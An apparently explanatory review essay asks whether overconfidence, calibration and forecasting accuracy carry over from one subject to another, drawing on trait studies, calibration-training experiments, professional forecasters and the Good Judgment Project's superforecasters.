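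The simulation is an imperfect benchmark because the simulated people ranged from almost certain of their scores to having almost no idea. If the real participants were all about equally unsure, the correlations would be low even if every format worked well. The second study used a topic people cared about more. A few hours before the first game of the 2023 NBA finals, 163 basketball fans predicted the winning margin and reported how confident they were. The average correlation between the same four formats rose to 0.20, but the width of a fan's 90% interval was still almost uncorrelated with how much she bet (−0.03).

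The correlation was 0.68 when the subject changed but the sliders stayed, and 0.11 or 0.20 when the format changed but the subject stayed. People who score high on actively open-minded thinking, meaning a willingness to consider evidence against their own views, drew narrower distributions with the sliders in the baseball study but gave wider 90% intervals in the blurred-image and basketball studies. How certain open-minded people look therefore also seems to depend on how researchers ask. The questions differed in content too, since the baseball sliders concerned other people's scores, but it would be rash to interpret the slider results as a general tendency to be too sure. In a field closer to real forecasting, Glaser and colleagues found in 2005 that overprecision about the stock market correlated only weakly across tasks two weeks apart.

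### Core overconfidence

Lawson and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the baseball researchers. They find that people differ reliably in a general trait they call core overconfidence, and that these differences are stable over both short and long periods. Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision all share this core. In an earlier version from 2023, which used questions about geography, history, literature and science, the three forms correlated with each other at between 0.22 and 0.59. In the 2026 version, core overconfidence is also related to narcissism and to actively open-minded thinking.

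Their method is the main reason for the difference. Instead of judging each correlation between two tests on its own, they use the tools that psychologists developed for intelligence and personality. These treat each test as a poor measurement of something unobserved, and use the pattern of correlations among many tests to estimate it. If the average correlation between tests is $r$, and each test reflects the trait equally well, the reliability of an average over $k$ tests is

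$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

If the correlation between tests is $r=0.12$, as it was for overestimation in the baseball study, combining three tests gives a reliability of 0.29 and combining twenty gives 0.73. Tests that correlate only weakly with each other can therefore measure a trait fairly reliably when enough of them are combined.

A reliable measure of core overconfidence would still predict a person's overestimation on any one test badly. With the same numbers, her average over twenty tests would correlate at only about 0.30 with her overestimation on the next one. Even an exact measure of her core overconfidence would correlate at only $\sqrt{0.12}$, or about 0.35. Core overconfidence could be very useful for predicting who will be most overconfident over dozens of decisions on different topics, but it is much less useful for predicting whether one forecaster is overconfident about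 one new subject.

Much of that unpredictability is luck on a ten-question test, which obscures how much of a person's *lasting* overconfidence is shared between subjects. Correcting for attenuation means dividing the correlation between subjects, 0.12, by the reliability of the measure. Using the football result of 0.29 as the reliability gives about 0.4. If that is right, lasting differences between people are partly general and largely specific to the task. The estimate is rough because the football result comes from a different sample and neither correlation is precise.

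Binnendyk and Pennycook provide data for the same calculation on other tasks. Besides judging the blurred images, about 300 people took a numeracy test and a cognitive reflection test, which consists of questions with tempting wrong answers. For example, if you overtake the person in second place in a race, you are now in second place, but the tempting answer is first. Overconfidence on the images correlated at 0.18 with overconfidence on numeracy and at 0.14 with overconfidence on cognitive reflection. Overconfidence on numeracy and overconfidence on cognitive reflection correlated at 0.32. In two later samples, people took the same kinds of tests twice, 15 days apart and with different questions. The correlations between their overconfidence on a task the first time and the second time ranged from 0.18 to 0.42.

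Dividing as before gives about 0.6 for images and numeracy, 0.4 for images and cognitive reflection, and nearly 1 for numeracy and cognitive reflection. The last figure probably reflects shared ability as much as shared confidence, since people who do badly on one reasoning test are likely to do badly on the other. All three figures may be a little high because people took the tests in a single sitting, when a passing mood could affect every answer. Even so, they suggest overconfidence carries over well between closely related tasks and about half as well between dissimilar ones. Binnendyk and Pennycook, who argue for a general trait, accept that their correlations were far lower than they would be if all three tasks measured the same thing.

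A correlation between different forms of overconfidence is weaker evidence for a trait than it seems, because overestimation and overplacement are both calculated by subtracting a person's actual score. If she does unusually badly on a quiz, both go up. In Binnendyk and Pennycook's data, the two forms correlated at 0.79 on the numeracy test and 0.84 on the cognitive reflection test, but the correlations between overestimation on one test and overplacement on the other were only about 0.3. Lawson and colleagues tested whether the core of overconfidence they found was really shared ability by running additional studies in which accuracy on one task was as unrelated as possible to accuracy on another. People still differed consistently in overconfidence.

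Research on twins is consistent with a modest general trait of overconfidence. *Heritability of different measures of overconfidence* (Tymula, 2025) studied 1,120 twins and found that genes account for about 19% of the variation in overestimation and 17% in overplacement. Most of the rest came from influences that twins do not share. In twin studies, that category normally includes measurement error, so a noisy test makes a trait look less heritable than it is. If only about 30% of the variation in overestimation is stable from week to week, as in the football study, genes would account for a large part of the stable variation.

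### What the two sides disagree about

Researchers disagree less about the data than their conclusions suggest. The baseball researchers acknowledge that nearly all their correlations were positive and call this weak support for a trait. But they say it is not enough to describe people as overconfident in general, and they point out that Big Five personality scores correlate at above 0.9 over a week, compared with 0.29 for overestimation in football.

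That comparison is harsh because a personality score combines answers to many questions, whereas overestimation in the football study came from one estimated score and the actual score on ten games. When Binnendyk and Pennycook had people rate their confidence after every blurred image, average confidence correlated at 0.77 over 15 days, about as well as the established questionnaires in the same study. Accuracy on the images didn't correlate over time, so the differences in confidence didn't reflect differences in skill. The contrast was similar in the baseball researchers' football data, where estimated scores correlated at 0.46 over a week and actual scores at 0.14.

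Whether this kind of stable confidence counts as overconfidence depends partly on the definition. Binnendyk and Pennycook argue that when people have no idea how well they are doing, subtracting their scores from their confidence only adds noise. The baseball researchers reply that overconfidence means confidence compared with the truth, so any measure of it has to take accuracy into account. Both are right about their own tasks, since confidence may be justified in a subject that people know something about. In the baseball study, for example, men rated themselves above other participants more than women did on all three tasks. But the men were better at the baseball predictions and the puzzles, so they overplaced themselves more than women did only on weight guessing.

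An experiment could settle the other disagreement. *Is Overconfidence a Trait?*, an adversarial collaboration that included the baseball researchers, found robust links between tasks. Those researchers now consider its reliance on one method a weakness. People rated the probability that each answer was right on every task, so someone who tends to choose high percentages would look overconfident on all of them.

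A better test would measure overconfidence with bets in one subject and 90% intervals in another, using enough questions to make each measure reliable. If overconfidence in the two subjects were still correlated, core overconfidence would be more than a habit of answering. The correlation might not persist, since correlations between formats were low in the image and basketball studies. But each of those studies used a single estimate, and the results might be different with fifty.

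If a person's overconfidence has been measured in only one subject, the safest assumption is that their overconfidence in other subjects is probably much closer to average. None of these studies supports assuming that the error will be the same size in another subject. The Swedish students went from slightly underconfident to clearly overconfident between two parts of the same exam, and the baseball fans' errors ranged from −0.2 to +3.6 points out of ten.

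### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A person's general level of confidence can carry over between subjects even if their ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones does not. Bornstein and Zickafoose measured this ability, called discrimination, with gamma. Like AUROC, gamma compares confidence in right answers with confidence in wrong ones, but it ignores ties and runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means confidence is uninformative. The students' gammas for the quiz and for the visitors had a correlation of only 0.16, and the correlation in the film experiment was 0.24.

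In 2019, Dentakos and colleagues found that people who were better calibrated in one of four domains tended to be better calibrated in the others, but their discrimination in one domain did not predict their discrimination in another. This is partly because calibration depends on a person's overall level of confidence, which carries over most reliably between subjects. Discrimination doesn't depend on that level, but it depends heavily on what the person knows about each subject.

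Psychologists have a measure that tries to remove the effect of knowledge too. It starts from $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime"), which describes how well someone does the task itself. In a task with two options, A and B,

$$d' = z(\text{share of A's called A})-z(\text{share of B's called A}),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For someone who does not favour either option, 69% correct corresponds to a $d'$ of 1, and 84% correct to a $d'$ of 2.

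Now imagine an ideal observer who uses all the evidence behind her answers when she rates her confidence. In the standard model, she has an AUROC of about 0.66 if her $d'$ is 1 and about 0.80 if it is 2. For a real person, we look at how well her confidence separates right from wrong and find the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to do equally well. That value is called meta-$d'$. Metacognitive efficiency is the ratio of the two:

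$$\text{efficiency}=\frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}.$$

If someone gets 84% right with an AUROC of 0.66, her meta-$d'$ is 1 and her efficiency is 0.5. Someone who gets 69% right with the same AUROC has an efficiency of 1. Their AUROCs make them look equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but the first person's confidence leaves out much of the information she has.

With this measure, discrimination looks more general. Mazancieux and colleagues (2020) tested people on four tasks and found that efficiency was shared in five of the six pairs of tasks. In *Domain-specific updating of metacognitive self-beliefs*, Hoogervorst, Banellis and Allen (2025) say the prevailing view is that self-monitoring is largely general, and that numerous studies point to a common factor like the one behind intelligence tests. They add that such a factor doesn't rule out domain-specific parts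 of metacognition.

Dentakos and Mazancieux may both be right. Suppose two people make equally good use of what they know, but one knows a lot about history and little about finance, and the other knows a lot about finance and little about history. Each could be equally efficient in both subjects, but the first would discriminate better in history and the second in finance. Across many people like this, plain discrimination wouldn't correlate between the subjects even if efficiency did.

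Lee and colleagues showed in 2018 that whether efficiency in one domain correlates with efficiency in another also depends on task format. They compared memory with vision, where earlier studies had disagreed, and found that efficiency correlated when both tasks asked people to choose between two options, but not when one of them used yes-or-no questions. Dividing by $d'$ therefore doesn't remove every difference between tasks, and a study that changes both subject and format can miss a general ability.

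Unreliable measures could also hide a link between subjects. In 1996, Stankov and Crawford tested people twice, a week apart. Of their four measures, only overconfidence was reliable across all six tests; calibration scores and two measures of discrimination were not. Rahnev found that most measures of metacognitive ability have poor reliability on retesting, which makes a null result hard to interpret. He notes that researchers have usually assumed the ability is a fairly stable trait. If the true correlation between two subjects were 0.3 and each measure had a reliability of 0.4, a study would need roughly 540 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

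Discrimination usually matters more than efficiency to someone choosing between experts. A doctor may use her limited knowledge of finance as efficiently as anyone could, but her confidence will still be a poor guide to which of her financial predictions are right.

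## Does calibration learned by training or at work carry over?

Someone who gets feedback on her confidence could learn a general rule, such as "widen your ranges" or "lower your confidence by ten points". Or she could learn how often one kind of case turns out a certain way, as a bridge player learns that a certain kind of hand wins seven times in ten.

A general rule for adjusting confidence is quick to learn. If someone answers 200 questions and gets two-thirds right, the standard error of their accuracy is about 3 points, small enough to reveal a large bias in their average confidence. But if the questions are split evenly among ten kinds, the standard error for each kind is about 11 points, so learning a separate accuracy for each kind takes far more practice.

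A rule should carry over to any subject where people remember to use it. But it shifts all their answers the same way, so it should worsen calibration in subjects where they were already calibrated or underconfident. Hit rates should help only with cases like the ones people practised on, but there they should improve discrimination as well as calibration.

### Training on general knowledge

In the classic training study, "Training for calibration" (1980), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave 24 people either 3 or 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions. After each session, they showed each person how well their stated probabilities had matched their results. Calibration improved, and almost all of the gain came after the first round of feedback, as we would expect if people were learning a rule.

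The gain spread to some other tasks. In a later review with Lawrence Phillips, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported modest improvement on questions with different content or difficulty, and on questions with four options instead of two. They found no improvement when people gave ranges for unknown quantities or judged whether handwriting was European or American. A rule like "lower your percentages" doesn't help with ranges because there are no percentages to lower. The handwriting result is harder to explain this way, since that task had two options, like the training task.

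Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, retested 15 of the trained people three months to a year after the training. They compared this group with 12 untrained people and 8 calibration researchers, including themselves. Everyone answered 500 two-option questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people.

| | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
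|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Confidence minus accuracy (points) | +5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Calibration term (lower is better) | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Rise in confidence per point of accuracy, hard to easy questions | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy at which the group would be neither over- nor underconfident | 78% | 63% | 58% |

The trained group had the best calibration score, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspected this was partly luck, because the test happened to be about as hard as the training. Training had lowered people's confidence without making it follow difficulty any better. The last two rows imply that on questions people get 58% right, the trained group would be about 4 points overconfident and the untrained group 13. On questions people get 81% right, the trained group would be 13 points underconfident and the untrained group only 2, so the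 training would have made calibration worse in an easy subject.

All eight researchers were underconfident. Years earlier, similar staff at the Oregon Research Institute who knew nothing about calibration had been severely overconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concluded that the eight researchers had tried so hard to avoid overconfidence that they overcorrected. The researchers adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of the questions more than the other groups did, but still far less than they should have.

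### Testing the training on another subject

*Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019) tested transfer more directly on 54 students and recent graduates in petroleum engineering. The participants gave 80% confidence ranges for general-knowledge quantities, such as how many countries the Nile crosses. Twenty-five then received a document with a plot of their ranges against the true answers, an explanation of overconfidence and encouragement to give wider ranges. The trained and untrained groups then answered new general-knowledge questions and a set about petroleum engineering, such as how much stiffer a certain sandstone is than coal.

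The share of the trained students' ranges that contained the answer rose from 42% to 59% on general knowledge. On petroleum engineering it was 50%, almost the same as for the students without feedback. The trained students seem to have kept about half of their gain relative to their own starting point, but none relative to the other students. The comparison with the other students deserves more weight, because the trained group started slightly lower and might have caught up without training. Even so, a study this small could easily miss a gain of 8 points.

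The format was the same throughout, and the advice to give wider ranges applies equally to questions about sandstone and questions about the Nile. Babadimas and colleagues suggest that the students didn't recognise that the lesson applied to their own field. They propose telling students outright to use the training in both subjects, which would show whether recognition is the obstacle. Students may also forget the lesson, since 31 of the 54 had already taken a course that taught calibration and were no better calibrated than the rest.

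Earlier studies also found partial transfer. In 1961, Adams and Adams trained people on a series of tasks and found that calibration also improved on an untrained task, though by less. Bornstein and Zickafoose found that feedback on general knowledge reduced overconfidence about eyewitness memory but did not improve calibration scores or discrimination. The feedback may therefore have lowered people's confidence without making them better at deciding which answers to doubt.

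People can carry some abstract rules from one subject to another. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught people the law of large numbers, which implies that large samples are more reliable than small ones. Brief sessions improved their reasoning about everyday problems. But people can use that rule to judge when to be more cautious, whereas the advice to "widen your ranges" is the same whatever the evidence.

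"Think of a reason why you might be wrong" is a better rule in this respect, because the reasons depend on the case. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, found that writing down a reason against the chosen answer improved calibration on general-knowledge questions. Writing down a reason in favour had no effect, and asking for one reason on each side did not improve it either. Goodman-Delahunty (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, tried a version on lawyers estimating their chances of achieving their goals in real cases. The lawyers were overconfident, and listing reasons they might fail did not improve their calibration.

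### Weather forecasters, bridge players and blackjack dealers

Weather forecasters are the standard example of people who learned calibration at work. In 1977, Murphy and Winkler found that American forecasters' probabilities of rain closely matched how often it rained. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, attribute results like this to detailed feedback, plenty of information and constant practice at stating probabilities. It also helps that a forecast can't change the weather. A waiter who gives bad service to customers he expects to tip badly will usually get bad tips, so he can't learn whether they would have tipped well after good service.

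Some of the forecasters' calibration also comes from statistical models, whose output they see before they state a probability. They wouldn't have those models for a question about an election.

Bridge players also get quick feedback, because they find out within minutes whether they have made their contract (the number of tricks they promised to win). In 1987, Keren found that the probabilities expert players gave for making their contracts were almost perfectly calibrated.

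Blackjack dealers see even more cases, thousands of hands a week. Yet in the mid-1980s Wagenaar and Keren found that dealers were no better calibrated than lay people about how often certain hands occur. They attributed this to dealers having little motivation to pay attention to the outcomes. A dealer must follow fixed rules, so he doesn't need to know the odds.

Wright and colleagues discuss dealers, weather forecasters and bridge players but cite no test of the same people outside their trade. That hardly matters for the dealers, who had no special calibration to carry over. But we still don't know whether the calibration of the forecasters and bridge players carries over. If they learned hit rates in their own work, we should expect them to be about as overconfident as other people on a history quiz.

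The closest available test comes from basketball, and it measures whether people's probabilities are consistent with one another, not whether they are calibrated. ESPN asked a panel of experts to predict playoff series, which a team wins by winning four games. For each series, the experts gave a team's chance of winning each game and its chance of winning the series. Green, Rao and Rothschild (2016), in *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise*, used the single-game chances to calculate the team's chance of winning the series, then compared the result with the chance the experts had given. The two differed by an average of 6.7 percentage points for the experts and 13 for readers of a basketball blog.

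The same experts then estimated the chance of drawing at least four black marbles when taking one marble from each of seven jars of black and red marbles. The proportions in the jars matched the chances that each expert had given for real games, so this was the same problem as the playoff series, but the average error rose to 14 points. When every jar contained 95 black marbles and 5 red ones, most experts put the chance at 95%, while the correct answer is over 99.98%.

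The experts improved with practice, from an average error of 16 points on the first two sets of jars to 11 on the next two. Novices who started at a similar level improved more slowly. So the experts' experience did help them on the new task, mainly by letting them learn it faster.

### Is ordinary experience enough?

*The UK public is overconfident* (Egan, 2024), a working paper from the Behavioural Insights Team, found that older adults were more often overconfident than younger ones. We would expect the opposite if everyday life taught people a general rule about their own confidence. A representative sample of 2,024 British adults each judged 30 statements true or false, such as "Bangalore is a city in Australia", and said how sure they were. On average they were 83% confident and 68% correct. Among people aged 55 and over, 84% were at least 5 points more confident than correct, compared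 with 73% of those aged 18 to 24.

Egan does not report confidence and accuracy separately by age, so the older group may have been more confident or may have known fewer of the answers. People's confidence changed little with difficulty. Egan randomly assigned them one of two lists of statements, and those with the harder list scored 4.7 points lower but were only 0.6 points less confident.

Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, measured the forms of overconfidence separately. In five studies, people guessed the weights of strangers from photographs and estimated their own and other people's scores. Age was unrelated to overestimation and overplacement. Older people were slightly more certain about how others had scored (a correlation of 0.11 across about 1,630 people in the first four studies).

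That correlation doesn't show that overprecision gets worse with age. People's estimates of others' scores were too spread out on average, so older participants' greater certainty brought them slightly closer to the truth. But older participants were also more certain of their own scores, and people were generally much too sure of those. In the fourth study, participants thought they had a 34% chance of having estimated their own score exactly, but only 12% had. On a task that asked for 90% ranges, 39% of the ranges contained the answer, and age made no detectable difference.

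Both papers compare people of different ages at one time, so differences between generations could hide some learning. Still, neither gives any sign that decades of ordinary life make people well calibrated. Prims and Moore attribute this to a lack of prompt, clear feedback in everyday life. Police officers, for example, become more confident with experience that they can spot lies, but they may not find out for years, if ever, whether a suspect was lying. Legal experience seems to have the same weakness, as Goodman-Delahunty found that lawyers with more years in practice were no better calibrated.

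### Which features of feedback matter for transfer?

The evidence best supports the view that calibration carries over between similar tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training improved calibration on other quiz questions but not on range estimates or handwriting judgments, and in the petroleum study a change of subject was enough to remove at least half of the gain. Which similarities matter is less clear, because most of these studies changed more than one thing at once.

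People seem to need repetition to learn hit rates, but repeating the same training does little to help it carry over to other subjects. Over eleven sessions of general knowledge questions, people learned little after the first round of feedback. Practising on varied tasks may work better, as Adams and Adams found. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) also reports that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% on a varied set of geopolitical questions. But none of these studies compared varied practice with the same amount of uniform practice and then tested both groups on a new subject.

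The argument that quick feedback matters rests on comparisons between professions, but weather forecasters differ from lawyers in much more than how soon they learn the outcome. None of the transfer studies varied the delay before feedback. Quick feedback can also fail if people don't know what to do with it. Sieck (2005) asked people to make judgments about prospective jurors and found that neither telling them the outcomes nor giving them ordinary calibration feedback reduced their overconfidence. An enhanced form of calibration feedback did, and it also made them rely more on a statistical equation that was better at the task than they were.

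## Do accurate forecasters stay accurate when the subject changes?

The short training course in *Developing expert political judgment* was part of the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. The project was one of five research groups that competed in ACE, the intelligence agency's tournament. From 2011 to 2015, it recruited thousands of volunteers to put probabilities on hundreds of world events, such as North Korea testing a nuclear device by April or Moody's downgrading Greek debt. At the end of each year, the organisers named the 2% of volunteers with the best scores superforecasters and put them in elite teams for the following year.

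The more a superforecaster's accuracy comes from general skill rather than knowledge of world politics, the more her forecasts about medicine or technology deserve special trust.

### From one year to the next

In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed 743 people who took part in both of the tournament's first two years. On average, they answered 121 of the 199 questions. Their mean Brier score was 0.30 on the tournament's 0-to-2 scale, compared with 0.53 for giving every outcome equal odds. Because people chose which questions to answer, the researchers compared each person's score on a question with everyone else's scores on the same question.

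The differences between people were consistent across questions, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.88. After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. On the remaining questions, the two groups still differed by an average of 0.54 on the standardised scale. That is a large gap, nearly twice the standard deviation of individual averages over the whole tournament (0.29).

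*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that forecasters' accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with their accuracy in the next, and that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters as a group did not fall back towards the average in either of two successive years.

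Individual skill alone would not explain that much persistence. If scores follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.65 between years, only about 27% of the top 2% should reach the top 2% again. The elite teams probably explain much of the difference, since even ordinary volunteers were more accurate in teams. A superforecaster's later record therefore partly reflects her teammates' help, which she may not have when someone consults her alone about a new subject.

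### One skill or several?

Stable yearly scores do not show that accuracy carries over between subjects, because each year's questions came from a similar mix. A forecaster who was superb on European economics and ordinary on everything else would beat the average every year as long as the tournament kept including questions on European economics.

The freedom to choose questions could strengthen this effect. Anyone who skipped a question received the average score of the others in the same experimental condition, so forecasters had a reason to answer only when they expected to beat that average. Mellers and colleagues left these substitute scores out of their analysis. Comparing people on the same question corrects for picking easy questions, but not for sticking to familiar subjects.

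Comparing accuracy by region is the closest these data come to testing whether accuracy carries over from one subject to another. Mellers and colleagues sorted the questions by region (the Eurozone, Latin America, China and so on), and separately by format and by how long they stayed open. People who were accurate on one set tended to be accurate on the others, and for each way of sorting, a single factor captured a large share of the variance. So accuracy about China and accuracy about Latin America don't seem to be entirely separate skills.

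But the paper does not give the correlations, and a single factor can account for most of the variance even when they are modest. Suppose accuracy in each of five regions correlates at 0.4 with accuracy in every other region. One component would then capture 52% of the variance, yet a forecaster's accuracy in one region would explain only 16% of the variance in another. Region is also an imperfect stand-in for subject, since questions about Greek debt and Chinese growth both draw on economics.

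The main gap in this evidence is that none of the studies discussed here reports how closely people's accuracy on one subject, such as elections, correlates with their accuracy on another, such as epidemics. The project has made its data public, though. If researchers divided the 199 questions equally among four subjects, the average person would have answered about 30 in each. An alpha of 0.88 for 121 questions implies a reliability of roughly 0.65 for 30. A correlation near 0.65 between subjects would mean that accuracy carried over almost completely, while one near 0.3 would mean that only about half of it did.

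Until someone does that calculation, the best clues come from what distinguished the accurate forecasters. How often they updated their forecasts was the strongest predictor of accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49. The correlation was 0.30 for both time spent on a question and being in a team, 0.22 for both intelligence and political knowledge, and 0.17 for training.

Some of these advantages should carry over to new subjects better than others. Intelligence helps in any subject, but knowing the rules of the UN Security Council doesn't help predict the result of a drug trial. Frequent updating helps only if the forecaster is still willing to do the work and news keeps arriving. When the researchers scored only people's first forecasts on each question, the effect of updating disappeared, as expected, but the other relationships remained strong.

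Superforecasters seem to be better at some tasks other than forecasting. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) gave two surveys to superforecasters, regular forecasters and undergraduates. In one task, participants assigned probabilities to phrases like "likely" and "almost certain" in different contexts. Other tasks tested whether they could choose informative evidence and update probabilities correctly, for example by estimating the chance that a woman with a positive test has breast cancer, given how common the disease is and how often the test gives false alarms. Superforecasters tied with or beat both other groups.

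These results suggest that superforecasters reason well about probability in general. They don't show that superforecasters would know enough about cancer to forecast the results of a new treatment. The comparison also can't isolate the skill superforecasters brought to the tournament, because they had worked in teams, while the regular forecasters had worked alone and without training.

### Good scores and good calibration

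Superforecasters earned their status through Brier scores, which reward both calibration and discrimination. Kokotajlo uses two examples to show that discrimination matters more among the best forecasters. Someone who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time scores 0.32 on the tournament's scale, around the middle of the field. Someone who always says 93% and is right 93% of the time scores 0.13, close to the best superforecasters. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their scores differ only because the second knows more about what will happen.

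Miscalibration raises the score much less. Being 10 points overconfident on every forecast adds only 0.02 on the same scale. A top forecaster who moved to an unfamiliar subject could therefore stay perfectly calibrated and still lose most of her advantage, because she would have to say 60% where she used to say 93%.

Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, measured calibration using 494,552 forecasts from 2,860 people over three years. They counted the outcome each person considered most likely as that person's prediction. On average, forecasters were 65.4% confident in these predictions and right 63.3% of the time, which made them far better calibrated than most people in laboratory studies. But events that forecasters called certain happened only 84% of the time.

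The organisers had randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, with or without an hour of training that warned about overconfidence.

| | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training improved forecasts mainly by lowering confidence, while teamwork mainly raised accuracy. Two people could therefore reach similar Brier scores in different ways, one by being well calibrated and the other by knowing more about the subject. A change of subject should hurt the second person more.

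Forecasters in the study also rated their own expertise on each question from 1 to 5, and these ratings were not strongly related to calibration or accuracy. This suggests that people can be well calibrated even on subjects they don't feel they know well.

This evidence is weak because people could research a topic before answering and may have skipped the questions they found most unfamiliar. The rating scale also changed each year, and in the third year it measured confidence in the forecast instead of expertise. The results are also averages for the whole group, so they don't show whether the people who were best calibrated on one subject were the best calibrated on another.

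### How long a record is enough?

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (*Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, 2021) studied how quickly a forecaster's record becomes informative. They used a later tournament from the same agency, in which 326 volunteers answered geopolitical questions in 2018. When they divided the 188 questions into an earlier and a later half, accuracy in the two halves correlated at 0.36 to 0.40, depending on the scoring method. These correlations are well below the 0.65 from the Good Judgment Project, but the average volunteer answered only 14 questions, so luck had more influence.

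Before any outcomes were known, the researchers could predict accuracy only from volunteers' backgrounds and test results, including intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge. These explained 14% of the lasting differences in accuracy between volunteers. Once 20 questions had been settled, volunteers' records in the tournament predicted later accuracy better than their traits did. At first, the most useful part of the record was the number of forecasts a volunteer had made. Past accuracy became the best predictor only after about 40 questions.

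With 80 questions settled, records and traits together explained 57% of the lasting differences in accuracy on the remaining questions. That figure depends on a statistical model that adjusts for how early people made their forecasts and for how well each question separates good forecasters from bad ones. With simple averages it was 34%. In 2019 the researchers repeated the analysis with 547 paid online workers, and the model explained 35% after 80 questions and 53% after 200. (These are questions the tournament had settled, and most people had answered only a fraction of them.)

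A person keeps traits such as intelligence when the subject changes. But these traits explained only 14% of the differences in accuracy among the volunteers and 11% among the paid workers, even within the subject the researchers tested. Both groups also took a political quiz and rated their confidence in their answers. Overconfidence on the quiz predicted forecasting accuracy inconsistently, even though the quiz and the forecasts were both about politics.

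All the questions in both years were geopolitical, which Himmelstein and colleagues list as a shortcoming. They say it is an open question how well their results would generalise to other domains. They suspect that past performance would be even more informative where forecasters know the subject well.

*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews more than 40 ways to identify good forecasters and groups them into five categories. Ranked roughly from most to least strongly related to skill, these are past accuracy, agreement with other forecasters, behaviour such as updating forecasts, psychological traits, and expertise, which includes qualifications, subject knowledge and how expert people say they are.

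Agreement with other forecasters is an especially useful measure of accuracy in a new subject because it doesn't require knowing the outcomes. The simplest version scores each person by the squared distance between her forecast and the crowd's average. If the crowd says 70% and she says 60%, she gets 0.01 whatever happens. This works as long as the crowd is roughly right. If the crowd says 90% about events that happen 60% of the time, the measure gives a perfect score to someone who copies the crowd and penalises a forecaster who correctly says 60%. In a subject where most people are overconfident, it would favour overconfident forecasters.

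### Experts outside their own field

Before the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock spent years testing professional experts on politics and economics. He collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts, according to a review of his later book *Superforecasting*. Many of the experts did worse than chance, and simple statistical rules beat them all. They were also overconfident, since about 15% of the events they gave little or no chance of happening did happen.

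Tetlock found that "dilettantes", forecasting outside their speciality, were no less accurate than specialists. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Arb, 2022) points out that the dilettantes were themselves experts with PhDs, so the finding doesn't show that amateurs can match experts, though people often cite it as evidence of that. Undergraduates did far worse than either group.

This makes the result more relevant to carry-over, because it suggests that educated political experts are, on average, about as accurate in a neighbouring field as in their own. But it doesn't show whether the best experts in their own field were also the best outside it. Many of them also had little accuracy to lose. If a specialist in Soviet politics does no better than chance on either the Soviet Union or South Africa, that is little evidence that skill carries over.

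How the experts thought mattered more than what they specialised in. Tetlock called those who explained everything with one big idea hedgehogs, and those who combined many small ideas foxes. Foxes forecast better and were less overconfident. Tetlock describes hedgehogs as aggressively extending their big idea into new domains, so they may be especially unreliable in a new subject. But it is hard to select foxes by asking people which they are. When the Good Judgment Project asked this in a single question, the answers correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.09).

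Specialist knowledge seemed to help more in two tournaments that the Forecasting Collaborative ran for social scientists, described in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023). In the first, 86 teams received past data on up to 12 measures of American society, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, and predicted monthly values for the year from May 2020. In the second, six months later, 120 teams made forecasts with newer data.

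On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public, though they beat the public on four of the 12 measures. Teams with scientific expertise in the topic they were forecasting were more accurate than those without it, as were teams that used simpler models and based their predictions on past data.

This study and Tetlock's asked for different kinds of forecasts, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Tetlock's experts mostly judged whether particular political events would happen. The social scientists predicted how a statistic would change over time, so someone who had worked with that statistic might know how much it normally moves. Expertise also wasn't randomly assigned, so the specialists may have forecast better for other reasons, such as putting more effort into the topics they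 cared about.

Only one of the top teams from the first tournament was also among the winners of the second. That is weak evidence against lasting skill, because rankings are noisy and the first tournament covered the start of the pandemic. Neither tournament measured calibration in the sense used here, because both scored how far single-number predictions were from the truth.

### Generalists against specialists

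If general forecasting skill carries over well enough, people with good records elsewhere should match specialists. Arb reviewed every study it could find comparing the two groups, but there were surprisingly few, and many were hard to interpret. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. In an unpublished extension of that work, a crowd of forecasters had an advantage of about 3% over a crowd of experts.

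The best-known evidence for generalists is the claim that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Arb traced the claim to a study by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, which compared forecasts from the Good Judgment Project with those from a prediction market, where US intelligence analysts bet on events and the price served as the forecast. The project's best method had an error score of 0.15, about 35% lower than the market's 0.23.

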